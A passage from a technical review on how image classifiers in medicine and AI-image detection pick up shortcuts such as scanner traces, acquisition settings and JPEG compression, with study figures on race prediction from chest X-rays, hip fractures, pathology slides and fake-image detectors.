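Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks might be recognising something else that differs between the groups, such as body size, by measuring how well each characteristic predicts race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the disease labels gave between 0.52 and 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65, far below the networks' scores.

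The researchers also tested whether networks could predict race when one characteristic was held constant. Among X-rays in which the radiologist found nothing wrong, the AUC was still between 0.91 and 0.95. To test bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients, they capped brightness at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks. The AUC for Black patients was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.95 on CheXpert. Capping brightness makes the brightest bones uniformly grey but leaves their outlines visible, so this experiment tests the role of bone density but not that of skeletal shape.

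A network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other tests. The paper lists this figure in a table but doesn't discuss it. Balancing the diseases may have left far fewer training images, which could explain some of the drop, but disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest.

### Which tests retrained the network

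*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes the degradation experiments in more detail. All of them used MIMIC-CXR, and some were retraining tests while others were fixed-model tests. The table gives the preprint's figures. The ranges for filters and for ninths of the image show how AUC for White patients varied across filters or positions. The other ranges show how results varied across the three groups.

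| Change to the X-rays | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | retrained | 0.63–0.66 |
| One range of frequencies kept | retrained | 0.75–0.91 |
| One ninth of the image removed | retrained | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | retrained | 0.60–0.88 |
| Gaussian blur | fixed | 0.59–0.64 |
| Random noise added | fixed | 0.64–0.72 |
| Area highlighted by the heatmap covered | fixed | 0.79–0.88 |
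| Everything except the lungs removed | fixed | 0.68–0.74 |
| Lungs removed | fixed | 0.85–0.87 |

For comparison, the fixed network scored 0.93 to 0.94 on unaltered X-rays.

The figures for blur are inconsistent. The text of both versions gives 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy ones, but the preprint's table gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noisy images and lower values for blurred ones. Someone may have mixed up the two rows. Whichever figures are correct, the network lost more than half of its advantage over chance when the images were blurred. The preprint's methods don't state the width of the blur, so it is hard to tell how much detail was missing.

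Gichoya and colleagues present the blur result as further evidence that information about race survives in poor images. The result does show this, but it is weak evidence about how much information survives, because the network had never trained on blurred X-rays.

Metal markers are unlikely to explain the result. Technicians often place one in a corner of an X-ray, and a network could learn to recognise the markers used in a particular place. But removing any one ninth of the image, including each corner, left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and a network trained only on the top centre of the image reached 0.88.

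### Resolution and frequency filters

In the resolution experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-34 at each of 12 image sizes. The next table shows nine of them.

| Pixels on a side | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
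| 320 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If an X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres across, a pixel covers 2.5 millimetres at 160 × 160 and 10 centimetres at 4 × 4. Detail finer than about 2.5 millimetres therefore adds little to the prediction, while detail between that size and a few centimetres adds a lot. Unless the researchers enlarged the small images again, the network's final feature grid had only one position for any image 32 pixels across or less, so the scores at the smallest sizes may understate what the images contain.

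The filtering experiments used another convolutional network, DenseNet-121. The researchers removed the frequencies outside a circle around the lowest frequencies (a low-pass filter) or inside it (a high-pass filter), then trained a new network on the filtered images. With the low-pass filter, accuracy dropped substantially only when the circle had shrunk to a size of about 10. With the high-pass filter, accuracy stayed high up to a size of about 100, by which point the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

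The text calls these sizes diameters, but a caption in the preprint indicates that they are radii. Suppose they are radii and the filtered images were 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for this network. A low-pass filter of size 10 then keeps only periods above about 22 pixels, roughly what a 20 × 20 thumbnail can hold. This agrees reasonably well with the resolution experiment, where the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 at 16 and 24 pixels. A high-pass filter of size 100 keeps only periods below about 2.2 pixels. (If the sizes are diameters, both periods are twice as long.)

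### Redundancy across frequencies

Networks can succeed with coarse content alone and with fine content alone if the two contain overlapping information. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training networks on one band of frequencies at a time and on everything except that band. The AUCs are for White patients.

| Band | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
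| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Five of the six bands are each enough on their own for an AUC of at least 0.84, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference. The small effect of removing a band therefore doesn't show that the band lacks information about race. When the researchers removed the range from 10 to 150, a new network still scored 0.82 with what was left at the two ends.

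A rough calculation shows how much the bands overlap. If the networks' scores follow bell curves and each band provides independent evidence, a classifier that combines the bands optimally should reach an AUC of

Φ(√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₆²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUC of one band. With the figures in the table, this gives 0.99. The network trained on the whole range from 10 to 150 scored 0.91, only slightly more than the best single band. Either the bands mostly carry the same information or the network combined them poorly, and the first seems more likely because removing a band did so little harm.

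Body shape, bones and machine settings could each produce this redundancy. A sharp edge consists of waves of many frequencies, so the edge of a rib or of the exposed area leaves traces in every band. A change in the X-ray dose can alter both the overall brightness and the fine grain of the noise. Filtering the images therefore can't distinguish between these causes.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude, on strong evidence, that filtering images is unlikely to prevent a medical network from detecting race. They could substantially weaken the race signal only by degrading the images so much that diagnosis would probably suffer too.

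### What a 4 × 4 X-ray can carry

A 4 × 4 greyscale image is 16 numbers, each the approximate average brightness of one sixteenth of the X-ray. Ribs and blood vessels are not visible. The numbers can still reflect the exposure, how much of the frame the chest fills, whether the image has dark borders, and how much of the neck and abdomen it shows. They also contain rough information about the body, because fat and breast tissue make parts of the image paler.

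The AUC at this size, 0.63 to 0.66, is close to the 0.65 that Gichoya and colleagues obtained from age, sex, disease and body size alone. The comparison is loose because the 0.65 comes from Emory patients. But a network that estimated a few such characteristics from the 16 numbers could plausibly do this well without any more direct clue to race.

Grey levels alone carry some information about self-reported race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each grey level, which removes all spatial structure. Decision trees trained on these percentages predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. Grey levels depend on both the patient's body and the machine's settings, so this result doesn't identify the cause either. A single brightness value is probably not enough,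 since Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, when they tried average pixel values for different tissues.

### View position and other acquisition settings

In 2024, William Lotter argued in *Nature Communications* that acquisition parameters influence the recognition of race in chest X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites his work as showing that technical parameters such as view position contribute substantially to this recognition.

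View position is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. For patients who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. For patients in bed, staff often use a portable machine and image from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The portable machine may also produce different contrast and noise. If hospitals image one racial group at the bedside more often than another, view position becomes a clue to race that could appear in both the coarse and the fine content of the image.

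Gichoya and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reported that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location still predicted race well. They added that their networks worked at other hospitals, and that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

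Even a single hospital can take its X-rays in more than one way. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, which come from one hospital, are portable front-to-back X-rays. Restricting the data to one machine removes differences between machines, but staff can still vary the exposure, the patient's position and the field of view (the part of the body in the frame). Good results at other hospitals make one hospital's habits an unlikely explanation, but the explanation could still be habits that most American hospitals share.

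View position alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.97, however. If a clue is either present or absent, and occurs in a share p of one group and q of the other, the best AUC it can give is

0.5 + (p − q)/2.

If 70% of one group and 50% of the other had bedside X-rays, using only this difference to predict race would give an AUC of 0.60. Reaching 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points. The networks must be combining several clues or using one with more than two possible values, and these results do not rule out differences in anatomy. Lotter's finding is compatible with the single-machine controls because acquisition settings can account for part of the signal and still leave enough for a network trained on one machine.

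*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo, Gichoya and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that framing and geometry matter for predicting race. The team randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the X-rays, which made position and apparent size unreliable clues. Networks became worse at predicting race, while networks trained on such images for diagnosis kept good accuracy and showed slightly smaller racial differences in error rate. The distortions may also have made race harder to learn for other reasons, so the drop does not measure how much framing contributes.

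Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, took a very different approach and attributed most of the effect to how the X-rays were taken and to hospital practice. They trained a network to predict race, selected the X-rays it confidently labelled White or Asian, and had an AI system describe the differences between the two sets. The descriptions for the White set included the position of catheters and breathing tubes, whereas seven of the top ten for the Asian set concerned normal findings.

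The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two sets of images can differ in ways the classifier never used. The system is also much more likely to report a catheter than a slight change in noise, which doesn't belong in a radiology report. And catheters are invisible at 4 × 4 pixels, so they cannot explain the result at that size.

### Evidence from heart scans

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, ran what amounts to a planted-cue experiment on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained on videos from one Los Angeles hospital predicted sex well but race poorly, with AUCs for race of 0.54 to 0.60 from the standard view. The researchers then selected training videos to vary how closely sex was correlated with race. In one training set, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were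 women. As this share approached 100%, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, roughly the same as for sex.

This shows that a network can appear to recognise race when it has learned to recognise sex. Sex doesn't explain the chest X-ray results, because the AUC there was high for men and women separately, but the example suggests that an unrecorded characteristic could have the same effect if it differed strongly between groups.

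*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found the opposite in heart MRI. Networks predicted race very accurately from a single image, and their accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart but fell when they cropped tightly around it. The heatmaps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. The chest X-ray network also did better without the lungs than with only the lungs, though it had not been retrained, so both kinds of image were unfamiliar to it.

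### Whether diagnostic networks use the information

A network trained to diagnose disease may contain information about race without using it. To measure this information, researchers freeze the network and train a new final classifier to predict race from its features. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and obtained AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on the same collection and obtained 0.64. They used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, but they also included Hispanic patients and had less training data. Their test set had equal numbers of positive cases from each racial group for each disease. The lower figure therefore isn't due to view position alone.

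They then trained diagnostic networks on X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. On CheXpert, which the networks had not seen in training, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis, to 0.696. On MIMIC-CXR itself, neither method changed race prediction much. Cropping therefore seems to remove some clues that carry over between hospitals, but the effect is small.

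Sutariya and Petersen also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. A network that has never seen an X-ray cannot have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, so finding information about race in a network's features is poor evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

The diagnoses themselves can still differ between groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), none of 299 chest X-ray models had a significant racial difference in diagnostic AUC on either of two hospital collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. But with the same decision threshold for everyone, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. This can happen if a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives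 one group higher scores overall. The higher scores could come from the model's use of race, but also from differences in how sick the patients were or how staff took the X-rays.

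## Scanner, hospital and file compression as clues to a diagnosis

A patient's condition can affect which scanner they get. Someone who has fallen and can't stand gets an X-ray in the emergency department, while someone with a sore hip may get one at an outpatient clinic, on a different machine. Each machine has its own resolution, sharpness, noise and way of storing files, so its images can carry traces of the machine that correlate with the patient's condition.

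Such traces seem to explain only part of the networks' success at predicting race. In at least one study, patient and hospital variables explained practically all of the success at predicting a diagnosis.

### Hip fractures

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group. About 3% showed a fracture. They shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels and ran it through a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's features to predict fracture, five patient characteristics (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order.

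All 20 classifiers did better than chance. The one for scanner model separated the two most common models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and the one for manufacturer scored 0.98. Fracture was much harder to predict from the images, with an AUC of 0.78. A model that received only hospital variables predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

To test whether the fracture classifier relied on such clues, the researchers changed the set of test X-rays without altering the images themselves. They kept the 207 X-rays with a fracture and chose a similar number without one, matching the two groups on more and more variables.

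| Matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient characteristics | 0.67 |
| Patient characteristics and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than guessing. Matching works like a cue-editing test, except that it leaves the traces in the pixels and removes their association with the label. The result doesn't show that the scanner alone was responsible, because the last step matched several hospital variables at once. Matching on patient characteristics also evened out the odds of a fracture between the two most common scanners, so the earlier drop to 0.67 may be partly a scanner effect.

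The design gave the classifier little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. The researchers reduced the network's 2,048 features to the ten combinations that captured the most variation between X-rays. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A crack in one bone adds little to the overall variation, so this step probably discarded much of the evidence of fractures while keeping information about the scanner.

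A hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide passed the same test, with an AUC of 0.99 both with and without matching. It located the hip joint, cropped the X-ray around it and analysed the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. If a whole X-ray shows 40 centimetres of the patient, each pixel covers 1.3 millimetres at Badgeley's resolution. With a 15-centimetre crop at Gale's resolution, each pixel covers 0.15 millimetres, which is small enough to show a hairline crack. Cropping also removes the edges of the film, where scanner-specific marks often are. But the result can't be attributed to resolution and cropping alone, because Gale and colleagues also had twice as many training images as Badgeley, a higher share of fractures, more carefully checked labels and fewer recorded variables to match on.

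### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans the glass slide at high magnification. The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, with eosin, which turns most other material pink. The shades depend on the recipe and the staining time, and the scanner also affects the image's colour, sharpness and compression.

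Many pathology networks learn from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of over 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide. The networks' AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. Networks that received only clinical data about the patients averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the image networks' performance.

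The researchers then corrected the colours, either by matching each slide to reference colours or by converting it to greyscale. Greyscale lowered the accuracy most, but the average AUC stayed above 0.850 for every type of cancer with every method. The corrections made some simple colour statistics more alike across hospitals but had little effect on second-order texture, which describes how often neighbouring pixels have particular combinations of grey levels.

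Differences in staining can survive colour correction, so a signal that remains after correction does not necessarily come from the scanner. Howard and colleagues took slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining fault to some of them. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, which fell only to 0.934 with the most effective correction.

A hospital signature inflates accuracy when slides from the same hospital are in both the training and the test set. Howard and colleagues therefore predicted 58 characteristics of patients and tumours twice, once with each hospital's slides spread over both sets and once with each hospital's slides kept in a single set. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics that they could predict with the hospitals mixed. The table shows some of the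 larger drops and a moderate one.

| Characteristic | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

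Predictions hardly worsened for characteristics with a clear basis in the appearance of the tissue, such as the grade of a kidney tumour. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance may explain part of the decline in predicting them.

The University of Chicago allowed a more direct check, because 17 of its 20 breast cancer patients in the test had African ancestry, unlike at any other hospital in the breast cancer set. When the hospitals were mixed in training, the networks more often misclassified tissue from the European patients there as African. This would be expected if the networks had learned to associate the hospital's signature with the ancestry of most of its patients.

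*Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 hospitals. Features from a network pretrained on images of everyday objects were enough to identify the hospital with 70% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 86% with features from a network that had the same architecture but was trained to classify cancers in TCGA. Training on cancer types may have taught the second network to rely on hospital signatures, or it may have produced features that describe tissue better in general.

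### Pathology foundation models

Most recent systems start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled slides, often hundreds of thousands. Developers usually leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models and found that the features of all ten were sensitive to the hospital, despite the varied pretraining data. The features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same centre.

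*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that accuracy in identifying the centre in that study was 93% to 99% for all but one model. It also describes a test of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who corrected both the colours of the slides and the features computed from them. Even together, these corrections did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

### Separating the scanner from the stain

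Differences in pixel size are unlikely to explain Howard's results, because the researchers sampled all slides at a fixed number of pixels per micrometre. They did not test whether networks could detect compression, but they cite a study by Fu and colleagues as evidence that JPEG quality strongly confounds classification in TCGA. They also acknowledge that staining and compression may be correlated.

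The best way to separate the effects of the scanner from those of the stain is to scan the same glass slides on several machines. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with 384 breast cancer slides and five scanners in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. Because the tissue and staining were identical and the researchers resampled all images to 0.435 micrometres per pixel, any remaining difference had to come from the scanners and their software.

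They tested 14 networks, 13 of them made for pathology. For each slide scanned on one scanner, they searched the scans from another scanner for the one with the most similar features. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, this search found the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, a network also trained on text, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2. When both scanners were the same model, it succeeded almost every time with all 14 networks.

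Classifiers trained on these features had fairly similar AUCs on all five scanners, but their predicted probabilities often shifted between scanners. As with the chest X-ray models in the previous section, a fixed decision threshold can therefore give different error rates even when the AUCs are equal.

Scans with the same pixel size still differed in sharpness. Thiringer and colleagues used an automatic measure of blur to discard blurry pieces of tissue from their TCGA training data, but skipped this step for the five-scanner set because, for some slides, the number of discarded pieces varied substantially with the scanner. Colours also differed visibly between scanners, so the scanner effect could come from colour, sharpness, noise or compression. Converting the matched scans to greyscale, or blurring the sharper scan of each pair to match the other, would help separate these causes.

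*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) describes simulations that change only the intensity and colour of the stain. It cites earlier work in which staining was among the strongest influences on performance, but notes that slides stained in the same way can look different on different scanners. Stain and scanner therefore interact, and neither may account for a fixed share of a hospital's signature.

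The effect on accuracy is not always large. In controlled experiments on soft tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found several foundation models encouragingly robust to changes in staining and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. One was Virchow, even though its features were among the least stable in the five-scanner study. A classifier can stay accurate when its features shift, as long as they shift in directions that matter little for its task.

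### Detail that the diagnosis needs

Blurring or shrinking all the images may not remove scanner traces, and it may remove detail needed for a diagnosis. In the hip X-rays, the scanner model was still perfectly recognisable at 299 pixels, while a thin fracture line may well have disappeared.

Small structures in tissue are similarly vulnerable. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested how well models classify cells in patches of 40 × 40 pixels. Gaussian blur of up to σ = 0.4 pixels made little difference, but accuracy clearly declined from σ = 0.8, and all models did much worse at σ = 1.6. By the formula in the first section, a blur of σ = 0.4 removes very little, leaving even the finest wave about 45% of its strength. A blur of σ = 1.6 halves the strength of waves with a period of 8.5 pixels, about a fifth of the patch. Some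 of the loss may occur because the models had little training on blurred images, but a hospital that used such a filter to hide which scanner was used would still have to check that it had not also hidden the features that distinguish the cells.

Networks can still outline larger structures when scans are heavily compressed. In *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation*, Kurmukov, Zavolovich and colleagues (2024) trained networks to outline organs and tumours in CT and MRI scans. They compressed the scans with JPEG 2000, a successor to JPEG that doesn't divide the image into 8 × 8 blocks, and trained a separate network at each compression rate. They scored the networks with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one and is 1 for a perfect match. On a set of abdominal CT scans, the average score was 0.87 without compression,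 0.86 at a rate of 20 to 1 and 0.80 at 50 to 1.

The averages hide large differences between organs. At 50 to 1 compression, the score of the worst-affected organ fell from 0.82 to 0.66, while that of the least affected fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. (The published table appears to list the organ names out of order, since it gives a tiny adrenal gland a much better score than the liver.) How much detail can safely be removed therefore depends on the structure. It also depends on the task, so a test on outlining an organ doesn't show how much detail is needed to find a small abnormality inside it.

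Compression can also bias measurements without making anything invisible. Pomarico, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the effect of image compression on supervised learning applications*, trained a program to outline microscopic beads and measured their total area before and after JPEG compression at 10 to 1. The area changed by 2%, ten times the variation due to ordinary camera noise, and individual beads came out slightly smaller on average. If one clinic compressed its images and another did not, the same program could find a difference in cell size between their patients where none existed. (Two of the researchers work for a company that sells a competing compression method, which did better in the comparison.)

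### Hidden processing in MRI research

The processing of stored images can also make results look better than they are, even when it is unrelated to the class. MRI scanners measure the spatial frequencies of an image, and software converts these into a picture with a Fourier transform. Measuring fewer frequencies shortens the scan, but an algorithm then has to fill in the missing information. Complete raw measurements are scarce, so researchers often download finished images, transform them back into frequencies, discard most of these and test how well an algorithm recovers the picture.

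Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2021), in *Subtle Data Crimes*, processed raw MRI data the way scanners and databases commonly do. In one example, they trained and tested a neural network on images stored at JPEG quality 75. Its error was 30% lower than with uncompressed images, although the reconstructions looked much the same. At qualities 50 and 20, the error fell further while the pictures became visibly worse.

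The error is lower because the reference image is compressed. JPEG rounds many weak coefficients to zero, which leaves a simpler picture to recover. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the compressed original, not the raw one, so the error did not count missing detail that JPEG had already removed.

Another hidden step had an even larger effect. Many scanners enlarge their images by surrounding the measured frequencies with zeros, which is called zero-padding. Doubling the width and height leaves the real measurements in the central quarter of the frequency grid. Researchers usually keep more frequencies near the centre than at the edges. In one of the schemes that Shimron and colleagues examined, the algorithm received 17% of the whole grid but 38% of the central quarter. It therefore had 38% of the real measurements, which made its task much easier than if it had only 17%.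 On knee scans, this doubling reduced the errors of three kinds of algorithm by 26% to 42%.

If every image in a dataset has gone through the same compression, the compression can't reveal the class, but a classifier's accuracy on that dataset may still differ from its accuracy on raw images.

### Matching and standardising the images

Researchers can choose the images so that each scanner contributes the same mix of diagnoses, or process the images so that the scanners become harder to tell apart. Badgeley's matching is an example of the first approach. Its main weakness is that researchers can match only on recorded variables, and Badgeley and colleagues pointed out that the largest public X-ray collections lacked details of the scanner and hospital routine. Matching also reduced their test set from 5,970 X-rays to 411, and close matches become harder to find as the number of variables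 grows. Matching the test set can expose a shortcut, but fixing the model would also require balanced training data.

Standardising the images keeps all the patients in the dataset, but it works only if the researchers reduce every image to the quality of the worst ones. Suppose one hospital stores X-rays 1,000 pixels wide and another stores them 2,000 pixels wide. Enlarging the first set makes the dimensions equal but leaves those images smoother. Shrinking the second set is better, though the scanners may still differ in sharpness, as they did in the five-scanner study.

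Recompressing everything at the same JPEG quality doesn't erase the earlier compression either. Take a coefficient of 45 for the finest pattern in a block, and suppose that one hospital saves its files at quality 60 and the other at quality 96. With the standard table from the first section, the steps are 79 and 8, so the stored values are 79 and 48. The next table shows what happens to these values when researchers save all the files again at a common quality. (It ignores the small errors from rounding pixels between the two saves.)

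| Common quality | Step | First saved at 60 | First saved at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 25 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

Even at quality 50, which is coarser than either hospital's setting, the two files differ. At quality 25 they match, but only because every coefficient of this pattern below 99 in magnitude becomes zero, whether it came from the hospital's software or from the disease. Saving all the original images at one quality before they reach the archive would avoid the problem, but researchers who work with existing collections can rarely do this. For CT and MRI segmentation, at least, the results of Kurmukov and colleagues suggest that moderate uniform compression would reduce accuracy only slightly.

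Images of the same tissue from several scanners allow a more selective correction, because a network can learn from them which differences to ignore. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and a training method that rewards consistent answers across the scans. The method made models more consistent without lowering their accuracy. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) applies a similar idea to predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer and gets better results across scanners. Thiringer and colleagues point out that this second method changes only the final classifier and leaves the foundation model's features as sensitive as before. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead adjusts the foundation model, using matched images with several stains and scanners.

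Researchers can also remove scanner information from a model's features and leave the image unchanged. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested this on images of white blood cells. The researchers found the three directions in feature space along which scanners differed most, removed them and retrained the final classifier. On images from other scanners, the average F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms, rose by 0.063, with no loss on the original scanner. The original classifiers had therefore probably relied partly on scanner traces, and in this case the cell types remained recognisable without them. The gain reached 0.145 for one general-purpose image model but was only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, a model specialised in blood cells. DinoBloom's errors on new scanners evidently had other causes.

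## Detectors of AI-generated images that learned JPEG compression and image size

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier that labels images as real or fake. Researchers usually train one on real photographs from the web, most of which are JPEG files, and on generated images saved as lossless PNG files. The classifier can then separate the two sets by recognising JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators. A medical classifier can similarly rely on signs of which scanner was used when the scanner correlates with the diagnosis, but here the researchers create the correlation when they assemble the dataset.

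Differences in JPEG compression between classes were a problem before modern image generators existed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that a dataset of doctored and genuine photographs used different JPEG qualities for the two classes. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough demonstration for generated images, using the large benchmark GenImage.

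### Compression and size in GenImage

GenImage combines ImageNet photographs with about as many images from eight generators. Researchers usually train a detector on real photographs and the output of one generator, then test it on all eight to see whether it recognises images from generators it was not trained on. Half of the test images are real, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Most of the real photographs are JPEG files of quality 96, while the generated images are uncompressed. The two classes also differ in size. The benchmark's standard detector, a ResNet-50, receives every picture at 224 × 224 pixels, so the amount of resizing varies from picture to picture.

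| Pictures | Width in pixels | Resizing to 224 |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | enlarged 1.75 times |
| GLIDE, ADM, VQDM | 256 | shrunk by a factor of 1.1 |
| Real photographs | varied, often around 450 | shrunk by a factor of about 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 512 | shrunk by a factor of 2.3 |
| Midjourney | 1,024 | shrunk by a factor of 4.6 |

A detector could learn to recognise how much the software resized a picture. It could also learn to detect distortion, because all the generated images are square and many photographs are not.

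Grommelt and colleagues found a similar difference in compression in five other datasets. In one of them, both classes were PNG files, but most of the photographs had originally been JPEGs. Converting a JPEG to PNG preserves the changes that compression made to the pixels, so images in the same format can still differ in compression.

### Compressing fakes and real photographs

Grommelt and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 detectors on the original GenImage data, and these were almost perfect on images from the generator they were trained on. When the researchers compressed the test images at quality 95, a mild setting, average accuracy over all combinations of training and test generator was 53.91%. At quality 80 it was 50.62%. The detectors still classified real photographs correctly, but they classified most of the fakes as real too.

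The result of this fixed-model test has two plausible explanations, either of which would make a detector call more fakes real. The detectors may have learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real, or the compression may have destroyed traces of generation, which often lie in the high frequencies that JPEG rounds most coarsely.

To separate the two, the researchers compressed real photographs. They took uncompressed, 1,024-pixel-wide pictures of faces from a collection called FFHQ and gave them to the detector trained on Midjourney images.

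| JPEG quality | Real faces labelled real |
|---|---|
| uncompressed | 80.45% |
| 95 | 94.84% |
| 90 | 98.93% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 70 | 99.99% |
| 60 | 100% |

Compressing the real photographs at quality 95 cut the detector's errors from about one face in five to one in twenty. The second explanation cannot account for this result, because a real photograph has no traces of generation for compression to destroy. Compression itself must therefore have moved the answers towards "real". The detector also used other evidence, since it was right about most of the uncompressed faces.

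The test does not show which effect of compression mattered. The detector may have responded to something that JPEG adds, such as the edges between blocks, or it may have used rich fine detail as a sign of a fake, which the compressed faces lacked. Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels with an ideal filter should remove all patterns that repeat at intervals under about 9 pixels, including the 8-pixel block grid. So the detector probably relied on traces that a real filter lets through or on slight changes to coarser patterns.

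Grommelt and colleagues did not use a mild blur to check whether the detector calls every damaged picture real, but a later experiment with a planted cue is good evidence that it doesn't.

### Planting the bias in either direction

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, trained three detectors on CLIP features of real photographs and matching images from the generator FLUX. For the first detector, they compressed only the real photographs, at quality 80. They compressed only the fakes for the second, and images of both classes at random qualities for the third.

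They then measured how compression changed each detector's score C, the predicted probability that a picture is fake:

shift = C(compressed picture) − C(original picture).

If compression only hides the evidence, scores for real photographs should rise towards 0.5 and scores for fakes should fall towards it, so the two average shifts roughly cancel. If the detector associates compression with one class, the shifts don't cancel and usually have the same sign. Ricker and colleagues therefore add the two average shifts and take the absolute value. They average this over several JPEG qualities to get a measure of bias between 0 and 2.

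| Pictures compressed in training | Shift for real | Shift for fake | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
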